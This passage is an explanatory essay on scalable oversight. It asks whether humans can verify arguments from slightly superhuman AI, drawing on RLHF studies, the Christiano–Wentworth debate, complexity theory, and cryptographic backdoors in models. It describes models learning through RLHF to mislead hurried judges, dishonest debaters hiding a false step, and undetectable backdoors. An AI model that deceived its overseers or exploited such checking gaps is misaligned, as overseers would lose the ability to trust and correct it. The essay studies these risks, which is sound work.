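# Whether a slightly superhuman AI could find arguments or counterexamples that humans cannot verify

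## The question and where it came from

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Most proposals in the field depend on the assumption that judging an answer takes less skill or less time than producing it. If the assumption holds, a person can supervise a system that is better than they are, much as an editor can supervise a reporter who is the better writer. If it fails, then beyond some level of ability supervisors can no longer judge a system's arguments, and their approval stops being good evidence that the work is right. Researchers disagree about where that level lies. Much of the disagreement is about whether a slightly superhuman system, meaning one somewhat better than the best humans at a task, could already produce arguments, or objections to arguments, whose correctness nobody can establish.

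### Training on approval

The assumption matters in practice because developers build human judgment into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. Both the ratings and the predictions measure what people approve of, which is only an indirect measure of correctness. When raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, training pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

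Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval of a model's answers can diverge from their correctness. They asked people to judge the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF, on 250 questions each. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other solved programming problems. The 35 people who judged reading questions had three minutes for each, while the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on which of two rewards was used in training, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the two rewards, the judges' error rate on reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance because each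 question had two possible answers. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The programming result came from how the model was rewarded. In a pilot, judges had mostly used two or three easy tests to check programs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests judges thought of, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

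The study's conclusions are limited by its small models and hurried judges, and also by how it determined the right answers. Panels of three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, and people who had time also wrote the full test suites for the programs. Every error in the study was therefore one that unhurried people could establish. Wen and colleagues showed that hurried checking failed, but they did not test whether some errors are beyond what patient, expert and well-assisted people can establish, which is much harder to do in an experiment.

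### The gap, and what oversight tries to do with it

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one. Checking a password is easier than guessing it, and substituting a number into an equation is easier than solving the equation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sees such asymmetries everywhere and expects AI to become much better at tasks that are easy to check than at others, because those tasks are the easiest to solve.

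If that prediction is right, it is only partly comforting for supervisors, because they would have weaker help on the tasks that are hard to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about AI in university mathematics, argues that overseeing work takes less effort than doing it when there is what the paper calls a bounded check. Without one, as when a reader must decide whether a proof step is valid or merely plausible, the reader needs about the same competence as the author, and often more, because avoiding a plausible error is easier than catching one.

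Definitions of scalable oversight have shifted from addressing a shortage of human time to addressing a shortage of human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes an example of each. In 2016, Amodei and co-authors described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and co-authors were describing it as supervising systems that might outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The 2026 paper reports no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

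*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the main obstacle to checking is time. A developer trains a model to read hundreds of pages of company records and output a yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could check the records, but would need days to produce a single training label. Agents make this shortage of time worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who face long streams of intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and outputs that often have no single correct answer to compare against.

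The shortage of ability is more serious here. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that an oversight mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. The main proposals all use AI to extend limited human judgment. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge (a person or a weaker model) decides between them. In recursive oversight, people judge AI output with help from AI assistants, and judge those assistants with the same kind of help.

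### A halting program and a pile of sand

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote early papers on both RLHF and debate, has been the most persistent defender of the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The claim's most persistent skeptic has been John Wentworth, another alignment researcher.

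The two had an early exchange in 2022 in the comments on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, to have AI systems do alignment research. Wentworth objected that selecting proposals for looking good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that, among all the ten-page documents a reviewer would judge to be good proposals, requiring a document to *be* good as well adds another complicated constraint, and that in a very large space each such constraint shrinks the number of qualifying documents exponentially. Another commenter gave a made-up example in which 2^200 documents look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A random promising document is then correct with probability 2^-100, and selecting harder for appearance does not provide the other 100 bits of selection needed to find a correct one.

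Christiano thought the argument proved too much, since it applies equally to a human author and reaches the same conclusion however good the reviewer is. He considered the reviewer's quality the whole issue. Wentworth replied that human authors do not draw documents at random. They can trust the process that produced their own proposal, and people find it hard to fake a whole train of thought for others to inspect. An AI that thinks differently from us might find it easier to fake a human-looking train of thought than to follow one. That is a fair point about AI, but it relies on a guess about how AI systems think rather than on the counting. Christiano's own estimate depended on how long the evaluation lasts. He said that fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing the work in a short evaluation, but he expected good work to rapidly become easier in a long one, where equally informed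 critics point out holes.

In the same thread, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people on their own can avoid accepting any bad proposal, which he thought was unlikely to be true. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was optimistic about this.

Wentworth then made the general case in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post of a few paragraphs. People who expect checking to be easy, he argued, usually have in mind the problems that computer scientists group under the label NP, and that group consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. For a counterexample he used computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually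 stop running:

- The generation task is to write a program that halts. Anyone can do this with a single line that prints a word.
- The verification task is to take a program and establish whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program.

Several commenters objected that writing a program and checking one are not comparable tasks. The programmer can choose to write an easy one, while the checker must be able to handle any program. A checker who received only one-line programs would have no trouble. Others pointed out that the programmer had given no reasons to believe the program halts. An overseer can ask for a proof that it does and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

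Christiano's reply was close to this second objection. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can meet the request by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, an overseer who receives a program whose halting depends on an unsolved question in logic can ask for another one.

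Wentworth answered that the main trouble was adversaries, not borderline cases. Checking gets hard when there is an adversary, because the check then has to work on whatever input the adversary picks. An adversary will look for an input that the overseer confidently accepts rather than one that is visibly borderline. He thought this is hard to see in everyday life because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check and nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He wrote that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review.

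Christiano replied that by that rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation does not need perfect detection. For fraud, he said, a meaningful chance of catching it is enough. He conceded that establishing the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw in one place, while the defender has to cover every place. But he said that this difficulty is about searching for the flaw, which other AI systems can help with, and that checking a reported flaw is quite easy in practice. So he asked Wentworth for a piece of software with a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to verify even after someone has pointed it out.

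### Three tasks under one word

Christiano's request makes sense only if we separate three tasks that people tend to call "verification". Suppose the treasurer of a sports club presents the year's accounts, which list four hundred payments.

If the accounts are right and the members want to establish that they are right, the members are *checking a correct result*. How hard this is depends a good deal on what the treasurer hands over. With a receipt attached to every payment it is a dull afternoon, and without receipts it may be impossible. (Theorists call extra material of this kind, which makes a claim quick to check, a witness.)

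Now suppose the treasurer has paid one invoice twice, under two slightly different descriptions. *Finding a flaw* like this means searching all four hundred lines without knowing whether there is anything to find.

Then a member says that payments 112 and 287 settled the same invoice. To *confirm the flaw*, the members compare those two lines with the invoice. This takes a few minutes, and hardly anyone in the room would need help.

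Confirming an error is not always so quick. The member might instead say that the club recorded a grant in the wrong year, because under the grant agreement the money did not belong to the club until it had finished the new roof. Checking that claim requires someone who knows accounting rules, and two accountants might disagree. Christiano was asking for a software example that would be as hard to confirm as the grant error, or much harder.

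Wentworth's examples mostly concern the first two tasks. Christiano and Leike favor a plan in which AI critics do the second task and people do the third. Evidence that people are bad at finding flaws is therefore only a weak objection to the plan. A strong objection would be a case where people struggle to confirm a flaw even after a critic points it out.

One commenter under Wentworth's post doubted that the plan could work even if confirming problems were easy, because the AI could keep reporting problems and the developers could keep fixing them without anyone gaining a reason to believe that the software does exactly what they want. Christiano's June post offers part of an answer. He imagines developers using training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. If a critic is rewarded for finding flaws and is good at it, its failure to find any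 is evidence that there are none. The strength of that evidence again depends on the third task, because judges who cannot tell a true objection from a false one will reward both, and the training will then produce critics that are good at sounding right.

A related difficulty is how much a judge must establish. Christiano remarked that if someone showed him a trick in a program that had seemed obviously never to halt, he would conclude that the matter was *no longer obvious*. That doubt is enough to reject suspicious work, since the judge can send the program back without settling whether the trick is real. But a critic that wanted to block good work could raise the same doubt with a clever false alarm. A judge who rejects everything that draws a plausible objection avoids bad work but risks ending up with no work at all. To keep good work, the judge must be able to tell when an objection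 is false.

### Existing and being found

Christiano also wrote that the question is whether "a slightly superhuman AI can find examples, not whether they exist". Among all possible thousand-page arguments, some would surely lead a careful expert to a false conclusion, but they harm an overseer only if the supervised AI can find one. Christiano added that the claim that such examples exist is nearly unfalsifiable. They are hard to find, so failing to find one is little evidence that none exist.

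The word "slightly" comes from how he and others expect oversight to proceed. Nobody proposes that unaided people should supervise a system vastly beyond them. In one reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's 2024 return to the subject, the hope is that people first align systems twice as smart as they are, then use those systems to help align ones four times as smart. If the first step fails, human effort alone is unlikely to rescue the second. The plan therefore depends mostly on the first step, and a hard case that only a vastly stronger system could construct would not affect that step.

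It also matters what the system is slightly superhuman at. One that is a little better than the best scientists but far better than the best con artists would be hard to supervise. In his June 2022 post, Christiano guessed that minds with a human profile of abilities would pass humans at research and persuasion at around the same time, in either order. But he thought AI was much more likely to be superhuman at research if developers wanted that, because they would train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many systems work together. He gave no data for these guesses.

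### Would anyone notice?

Wentworth did not supply the example Christiano had asked for. He argued that if some flaws were hard to confirm even after someone pointed them out, he would usually expect not to notice them, and if someone displayed one, it would presumably be difficult to verify that it *was* one. He concluded that not having seen such cases is very weak evidence against them, and that "we are forced to fall back on priors".

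Wentworth's argument is sound when applied to people who have merely gone about their lives without meeting a hard case, but it loses its force once someone looks where a hard case would show. Suppose someone starts with even odds that hard cases are common, and that none would turn up if they were rare. If common cases would still go unnoticed nine times in ten, having noticed none lowers the estimate from 50% to about 47%. But if someone had carried out a search that would have found a case four times in five if they were common, an empty result would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%.

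Wentworth offered one piece of indirect evidence: jury trials are notoriously unreliable. He inferred that there must be cases where one lawyer points out the hole in another's argument and a juror of ordinary ability cannot verify it. He thought it would be a large jump to suppose that cleverer people have no similar problem at their own level. A commenter answered that juries can go wrong in at least three ways. The court may fail to explain the criteria, the jurors may know the criteria and ignore them, or they may sincerely try to apply them and fail. Only the last supports Wentworth's argument, and the commenter thought it was probably the least significant. The jury would also have to misjudge the arguments it heard. If the lawyers never had the crucial fact, a wrong verdict is no evidence about whether jurors can confirm a flaw.

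The objection is right, and neither side offered any data, so the appeal to juries' reputation adds very little. Juries could still be informative if someone studied real trials in which a lawyer had correctly identified the decisive flaw and measured how often the jurors followed the argument.

Christiano's main reply was that problems vary in how hard they are to recognize. People can check whether some take an hour to recognize, or ten hours, or a hundred, and whether some require special expertise. This seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, because it replaces a case that nobody could ever recognize with a quantity that people can measure. If flaws that nobody could ever confirm were common, one would expect to find many that take at least a week to confirm.

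He also suggested asking whether anyone can construct a hard case, or even believes they could, and looking where there is ground truth, meaning a correct answer that can be established independently of the argument for it. If Alice claims that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove her point by breaking into the system. Everyone then knows that her claim was correct, though the others had been unable to confirm it. Christiano had already looked at some entries from a contest in deceptive programming, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. He said he was "legitimately interested" in counterexamples, and left Wentworth the last word.

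Neither of them discussed one kind of trace in that thread. When people cannot confirm a flaw and have no outside way to settle the matter, the result may look like an ordinary long-running disagreement between competent people who have all heard the objections. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post noted that the closest thing anyone can watch to AI systems debating alignment is people debating alignment, and that both men had seen plenty of it. Another found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Such stalemates also come from vague claims and missing data, so they prove little, but they weaken the idea that hard cases would leave no trace.

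In a comment under the 2024 post, Wentworth gave what may be his best candidate for a claim that is hard to confirm, and it does not depend on elaborate trickery. He imagines an AI giving him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He says he could not verify it because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. More time or intelligence in following the steps would not help, because he lacks a clear standard for judging those assumptions. He would have the same problem verifying an objection to the proof.

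In the post, Wentworth argued that most goods in his house are bad in ways he did not know to look for. Several readers replied that this shows verification is not *easy*, but does not show that it is no easier than generation. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would still do far worse at building one. Some also said he had misdescribed Christiano's view. Wentworth responded that the comparison may not matter for safety, because even one property that is both necessary for survival and hard to verify would block handing over the work of aligning a system, however easy its other properties are to verify. This argument is serious when a single failure would be catastrophic. It is less serious where overseers can catch milder failures of the same sort first and learn from them, which was roughly the answer he got.

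### What each kind of evidence could settle

Complexity theory can show which claims a weak checker can verify with help from a stronger prover, and what resources this takes. It can also prove that some claims can't be verified this way. The checkers it studies never get tired or misread a definition, so a proof that they can verify a claim shows only what people could do at best.

AI-written mathematics comes closer to Christiano's scale of hours, because we can record how long specialists take to accept a new argument or agree on where it fails. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, we know the proof is valid even if no person has understood it. But the systems that write these proofs are usually trying to be right, so the proofs are a much better test of whether people can verify difficult arguments than of whether they can verify arguments from an adversary like Wentworth's.

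Security is the natural place to look for the example Christiano wanted, because it has real adversaries and a working attack settles whether a flaw is real. The example would be a true report of a flaw that skilled reviewers dismissed, or could not decide on for weeks, until somebody ran the attack.

In experiments with human or AI judges, the experimenter knows the answer and withholds it from the judge. The experimenter can then directly count how often judges accept true objections and how often they accept false ones, which no other source of evidence allows. But the experiments are limited to questions somebody can already answer, and the experimenter must imitate the gap between a superhuman AI and a human by giving the judge less time, less information or a weaker model.

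The refrigerator problem is worst in open-ended research, which is also where overseers would most like to use AI. Without an answer key, researchers can measure whether expert reviewers agree and whether their verdicts survive later results. But if every reviewer missed the same flaw, that would count as agreement.

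## What complexity theory says about checking a stronger prover

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since the 1980s, researchers in the field have studied how a weak checker can verify the claims of a stronger prover. Several of their results are more encouraging than the experience of reviewing papers would suggest, but they depend on conditions that people may not meet.

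### Four classes of question

Theorists call a computation fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Four classes of yes-or-no questions matter here.

- P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as whether 83 times 97 equals 8051.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is one, and the number 83 is a witness.
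- co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a witness. "Does this program run for a full second without crashing on every input of up to 100 characters?" is one, because a single input that crashes it proves the answer is no.
- PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Who wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves, is a PSPACE question.

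P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and both of those lie inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that all four differ, but nobody has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved in late November 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's Claude found a proof that same month that two related algebraic classes differ.

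Checking is easy in NP by definition, as Wentworth complained. A commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* thought Wentworth had given complexity theory too little credit. If we fix a problem and allow any valid way of proving answers, checking is never harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. The conjecture that P and NP differ adds the substantial claim that for some problems checking is feasible and solving is not.

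### One multiplication

Someone looking for the factors of 8051 can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed on the 23rd prime, 83. If somebody supplies the factors 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms them.

The difference between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the length of the number. In September 2026, Stephen Weis published the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number in *RSA-896*, having found them with Claude's help. Eisele reports that finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of work for one graphics processor). Checking them still takes one multiplication, which a laptop does in far less than a second.

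Whoever made the challenge number knew its factors from the start, without being any better at factoring than anyone else. Another commenter thought this was a better example than Wentworth's halting program. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of two primes, but very hard to tell whether a large number from someone else is one. The generator has a secret that the checker lacks. An overseer can demand the factors along with the number, but that doesn't work when the secret is a flaw, because the overseer doesn't know what to ask for and a dishonest generator has no reason to reveal the flaw.

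### Claims that nothing is wrong

"This plan contains no hidden flaw" is a universal claim because it covers every possible flaw. Someone who disagrees needs to produce only one flaw as a witness, but someone who agrees has no equally short evidence to offer. In the club accounts, the member who points to the duplicate payments has a witness, while a treasurer who says that there are no errors is making a universal claim.

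One commenter made the same point about a plan that might carry a secret message. Even when there is no message, seeing the plan does not make that easy to verify. He thought that deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE. That makes sense, because the answer depends on how everyone else could respond and what could follow.

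A universal claim can still have a short witness that nobody expected. The number 8053 is prime, meaning that *no* smaller number except 1 divides it. The obvious way to check this is to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is hopeless for a number with hundreds of digits. But Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime. So the universal form of "this plan has no hidden flaw" is a reason to expect the claim to be hard to check, but it does not prove that checking it is infeasible. Much depends on whether the designer built the plan so that its soundness is easy to show.

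### Random questions

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak verifier questions a prover who may be far more capable and may be lying. Suppose Nina is colour-blind and Tom claims that two socks that look identical to her are different colours.

1. Nina holds up the socks, one in each hand, and lets Tom look.
2. She puts them behind her back and tosses a coin. On heads she swaps them, and on tails she does not.
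3. She holds them up again and asks Tom whether she swapped them.
4. If he is wrong, she rejects his claim. If he is right, she repeats the test with a new toss.

If the colours differ, Tom is right every time. If the socks are identical, nothing he sees depends on the coin, so he is right half the time however clever he is, and he gets through ten rounds with probability 1/1024. If he does get through all ten, Nina has good evidence of a difference she cannot see, without needing to match Tom's ability.

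Repetition works the same way for other error rates. A false claim that survives one check with probability 0.3 survives ten independent checks with probability 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that conversations of this kind let a polynomial-time verifier check every claim in PSPACE, including universal claims with no known short witness. The method translates the claim into equations that, if false, fail at almost every point, so a check at a random point will probably catch even an error confined to one case of the original claim.

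The calculation can fail for human judges because their errors may repeat from one check to the next. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of false claims on a single check, but that figure includes 5% of all false claims that the judge accepts every time because of a misunderstanding. Ten checks catch almost all the others, so about 5% of false claims still get through, more than 8,000 times the share the calculation predicts. Adding judges doesn't help if they share the misunderstanding, for example because they all learned the subject from the same textbook.

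Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derived guarantees for a fallible human verifier. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. Even if every incorrect check lets the claim through, a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The chance of accepting a false claim is at most the product of these bounds over all rounds, whatever strategy the AI uses. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over the rounds, of the probability that the AI answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. Each extra check therefore makes it harder for a false claim to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

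In one of their examples, a check done correctly catches a false claim 80% of the time, the person does about 98% of checks correctly, and the AI always answers adequately. With 2 to 11 checks, the person then accepts at most 10% of false claims and rejects at most 20% of true ones.

Random checking works much less well for a conference schedule. Suppose an organizer tests whether a schedule with 100 requirements is free of conflicts by checking requirements drawn at random. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting it. With *c* at 0.9, the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, which is enough checks to go through the whole list three times. After that many checks, the minimum chance of accepting a correct schedule that the formula guarantees is close to zero. The difficulty is that a conflict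 in a schedule stays in one place, and nothing spreads it out as Shamir's equations do. Most arguments in ordinary language look more like the schedule in this respect.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the bound on human error holds after every possible course of the conversation, including one in which the AI answers truthfully but in a way that makes the check easier to botch. This is about as hard to establish as independence between rounds, which they do not assume, and a success rate averaged over people or tasks does not establish it. They also did not measure how people perform. In their comparison of two ways to check a matrix product, five small random checks meet both error targets and one full recalculation misses one of them, but the recalculation also meets both if its assumed mental load is halved.

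### Two provers and a judge

Objections can also be hard to confirm. If a Go player claims that an opponent's move was a mistake, the witness would be a strong reply. But the reply is strong only if it holds up against every answer, which means finding a strong reply to each of those answers in turn. An amateur who sees the reply may not be able to tell whether it refutes the move. This is the theoretical form of the example Christiano asked Wentworth for, a flaw that is hard to verify even after someone points it out.

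*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and analyzes which questions it can decide with help from debaters. Alone, the judge can answer questions in P. With one debater who supplies evidence, it can answer questions in NP. Adding an opponent who can reply takes the judge one level up the polynomial hierarchy, to questions of the form "is there an *x* such that for every *y* the judge accepts?", and each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, meaning that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

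Their example is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, and suppose Alice claims 26.

1. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to split it. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The true figures are 15 and 10, and Bob disputes the upper half.
2. Alice splits that range too. Since her parts must add up to her total, at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a false one each time.
3. After six splits they have reached a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime.
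4. The judge checks that one number. It is 7 times 13, and Alice loses.

For a count of the primes up to 10^100, about 333 splits are enough. The judge does some addition and one primality test, and doesn't need to know how the primes were counted.

The proof assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge is an error-free algorithm and that the question has a precise formal statement. Irving and colleagues wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only" and that whether people judge well enough is an empirical matter. They worried that in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference, but the judge may not know what the words in it mean. Their other concerns were that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and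 that some sound reasoning combines many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument.

Irving and colleagues also described a case where local checking fails even with a careful judge. If the question is how a process with random noise will turn out, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. The opponent then has no single bad step to point to, and they left open how a natural debate could deal with this.

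### Flaws that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as promised, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

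Their simplest method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker that overrides the model's normal answer when certain digits of the input form a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

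A person who reads the model's code might still notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also removed that weakness for some simple networks with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from an honest model, even given every weight and all the training data. One version of this proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. That assumption has come under new scrutiny. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) links to an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, which a panel of cryptographers had published by the beginning of December 2026.

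In these constructions, such a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody reveals the key. The bank takes an ordinary application, uses the key to change it slightly, and runs the model on both versions. If the trivial change turns a rejection into an approval, the flaw is confirmed. The same is true of the backdoors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026). For a class of deeper networks, they made honest and tampered models so similar that even unlimited computing power gives almost no help in telling them apart. Anyone with the key can make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and can confirm this by running the model twice.

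These theorems therefore limit our ability to find flaws or establish that there are none, but they don't contradict Christiano's claim about confirming flaws. They do weaken his plan, because an AI critic that lacks the key can't find the backdoor either, so its failure to object is no evidence that the model is clean. An overseer instead has to control how the model is made, for example by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that averaging a model's answers over slightly altered inputs can neutralize an undiscovered backdoor, as long as the key changes the input only slightly.

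The attacker also needs the right kind of access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Such an attack works only if the model can learn the secret rule from those labels, in which case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure. The defender still needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get.

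### What a superhuman system could actually compute

In the prime-counting debate, the judge's work is easy even when the limit is a number with 100 zeros, but no known method could give Alice or Bob the true count in any reasonable time. The theorem assumes they have abilities that no machine is likely to have.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to this way of modelling superhuman AI. Many computer scientists accept the thesis that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. An AI, however intelligent, is such a device, so Lechner and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the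 cases that occur in nature. They conclude that the theory should centre on learning.

Factoring is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP, but it shows the difference between better engineering and a new kind of power. Weis and Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a number of the size that protects ordinary internet traffic is still about 35 billion times harder to factor.

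Lechner and colleagues then modelled debate as a learning problem, in which debaters who do not know the judge's standards must learn them from verdicts. They constructed a case where opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. They also showed that if the debaters would make at most *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels it is trying to predict, *k* wrong labels lead to only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. This result is more worrying for human oversight than the PSPACE theorem is reassuring, because people will certainly give some wrong verdicts. The bad cases are artificial, however, and nobody has shown that real debates resemble them.

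### From worst cases to people

A worst-case theorem concerns the hardest inputs of each length, as the length grows without limit. Even if no fast method solves a problem in general, the cases people care about may be easy, so the theorem cannot show that any particular thousand-page argument is uncheckable. Cryptographic results are more informative here because they concern hard instances that someone can generate at will. For example, a company could plant a backdoor today without any superhuman ability.

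Polynomial time is also a poor measure of human effort. If the number of steps in a check grows with the cube of the argument's length, an argument of 1,000 lines takes a billion steps. A computer does that in about a second, while a person doing one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 years. Whether people can check an argument depends on its size and on their knowledge and attention, and complexity classes don't describe any of these.

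The theory also doesn't model a prover that is only slightly superhuman. A guarantee that holds against an all-powerful liar also holds against a weaker one, so the limits on what Tom can get past Nina still apply. But a judge in a debate relies on the opponent to expose the lie, so the opponent must be strong enough to find it. Bob wins the argument about primes only because he knows which half of the range contains the false count. An opponent who is only a little better than people may know that Alice's total is wrong without being able to tell which half is wrong.

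## Debate, recursive oversight and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are the best-known proposals for using AI to help people oversee AI. All three replace a judgment that is too hard for a person with smaller ones that the person can make, and they leave the search for flaws to the AI systems. In 2020, researchers reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw nobody in the debate can locate.

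### Three ways to help a judge

Suppose an AI has translated a 300-page elevator maintenance manual from Finnish into English, and the person who has to approve the translation doesn't read Finnish.

In a debate, one AI system defends the translation and another can attack it. Irving and colleagues have the two take turns making short statements, after which the person decides who said the most useful true things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. They base the method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The critic might say that a warning on page 212 has lost its "don't". The defender must answer that point, because a debater who switches to another argument loses. The dispute therefore follows a single path through the manual and ends at something small, perhaps the meaning of one Finnish word, which the person can look up. The person's task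 is to confirm a flaw. Neither system has to attack a good translation, since both may defend it.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Here the person splits the question of whether the translation is accurate into smaller ones, such as whether each chapter is accurate, and asks copies of an AI model to answer them. The person combines the replies into an overall answer, and developers train the model to give such answers directly. Copies of the improved model then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person has to verify only a small result, that the overall answer follows from the replies if the replies are right.

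Leike and his co-authors proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. People still rate whole outputs, as in RLHF, but with help from AI assistants. One assistant might compare all the numbers in the two texts, and another might list Finnish sentences that have no English counterpart. Developers train these assistants the same way, with raters who have simpler assistants. The rater confirms the flaws that the assistants report, but also has to judge the whole translation, which includes recognising a correct one. If the assistants report nothing, the rater has little to go on except their past reliability.

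### One false step among 1,024

Alice argues for a false conclusion in 1,024 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. Bob chooses which half of the argument Alice has to defend, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left for the judge to check.

If Bob knows where the false step is, halving works as it did in the debate about primes. After ten rounds the judge looks at the false step and Alice loses.

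If Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is, he can only guess. He guesses right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise the judge looks at a true step and Alice wins. Bob would need more than 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the false step at least once, which is more work than reading all 1,024 steps.

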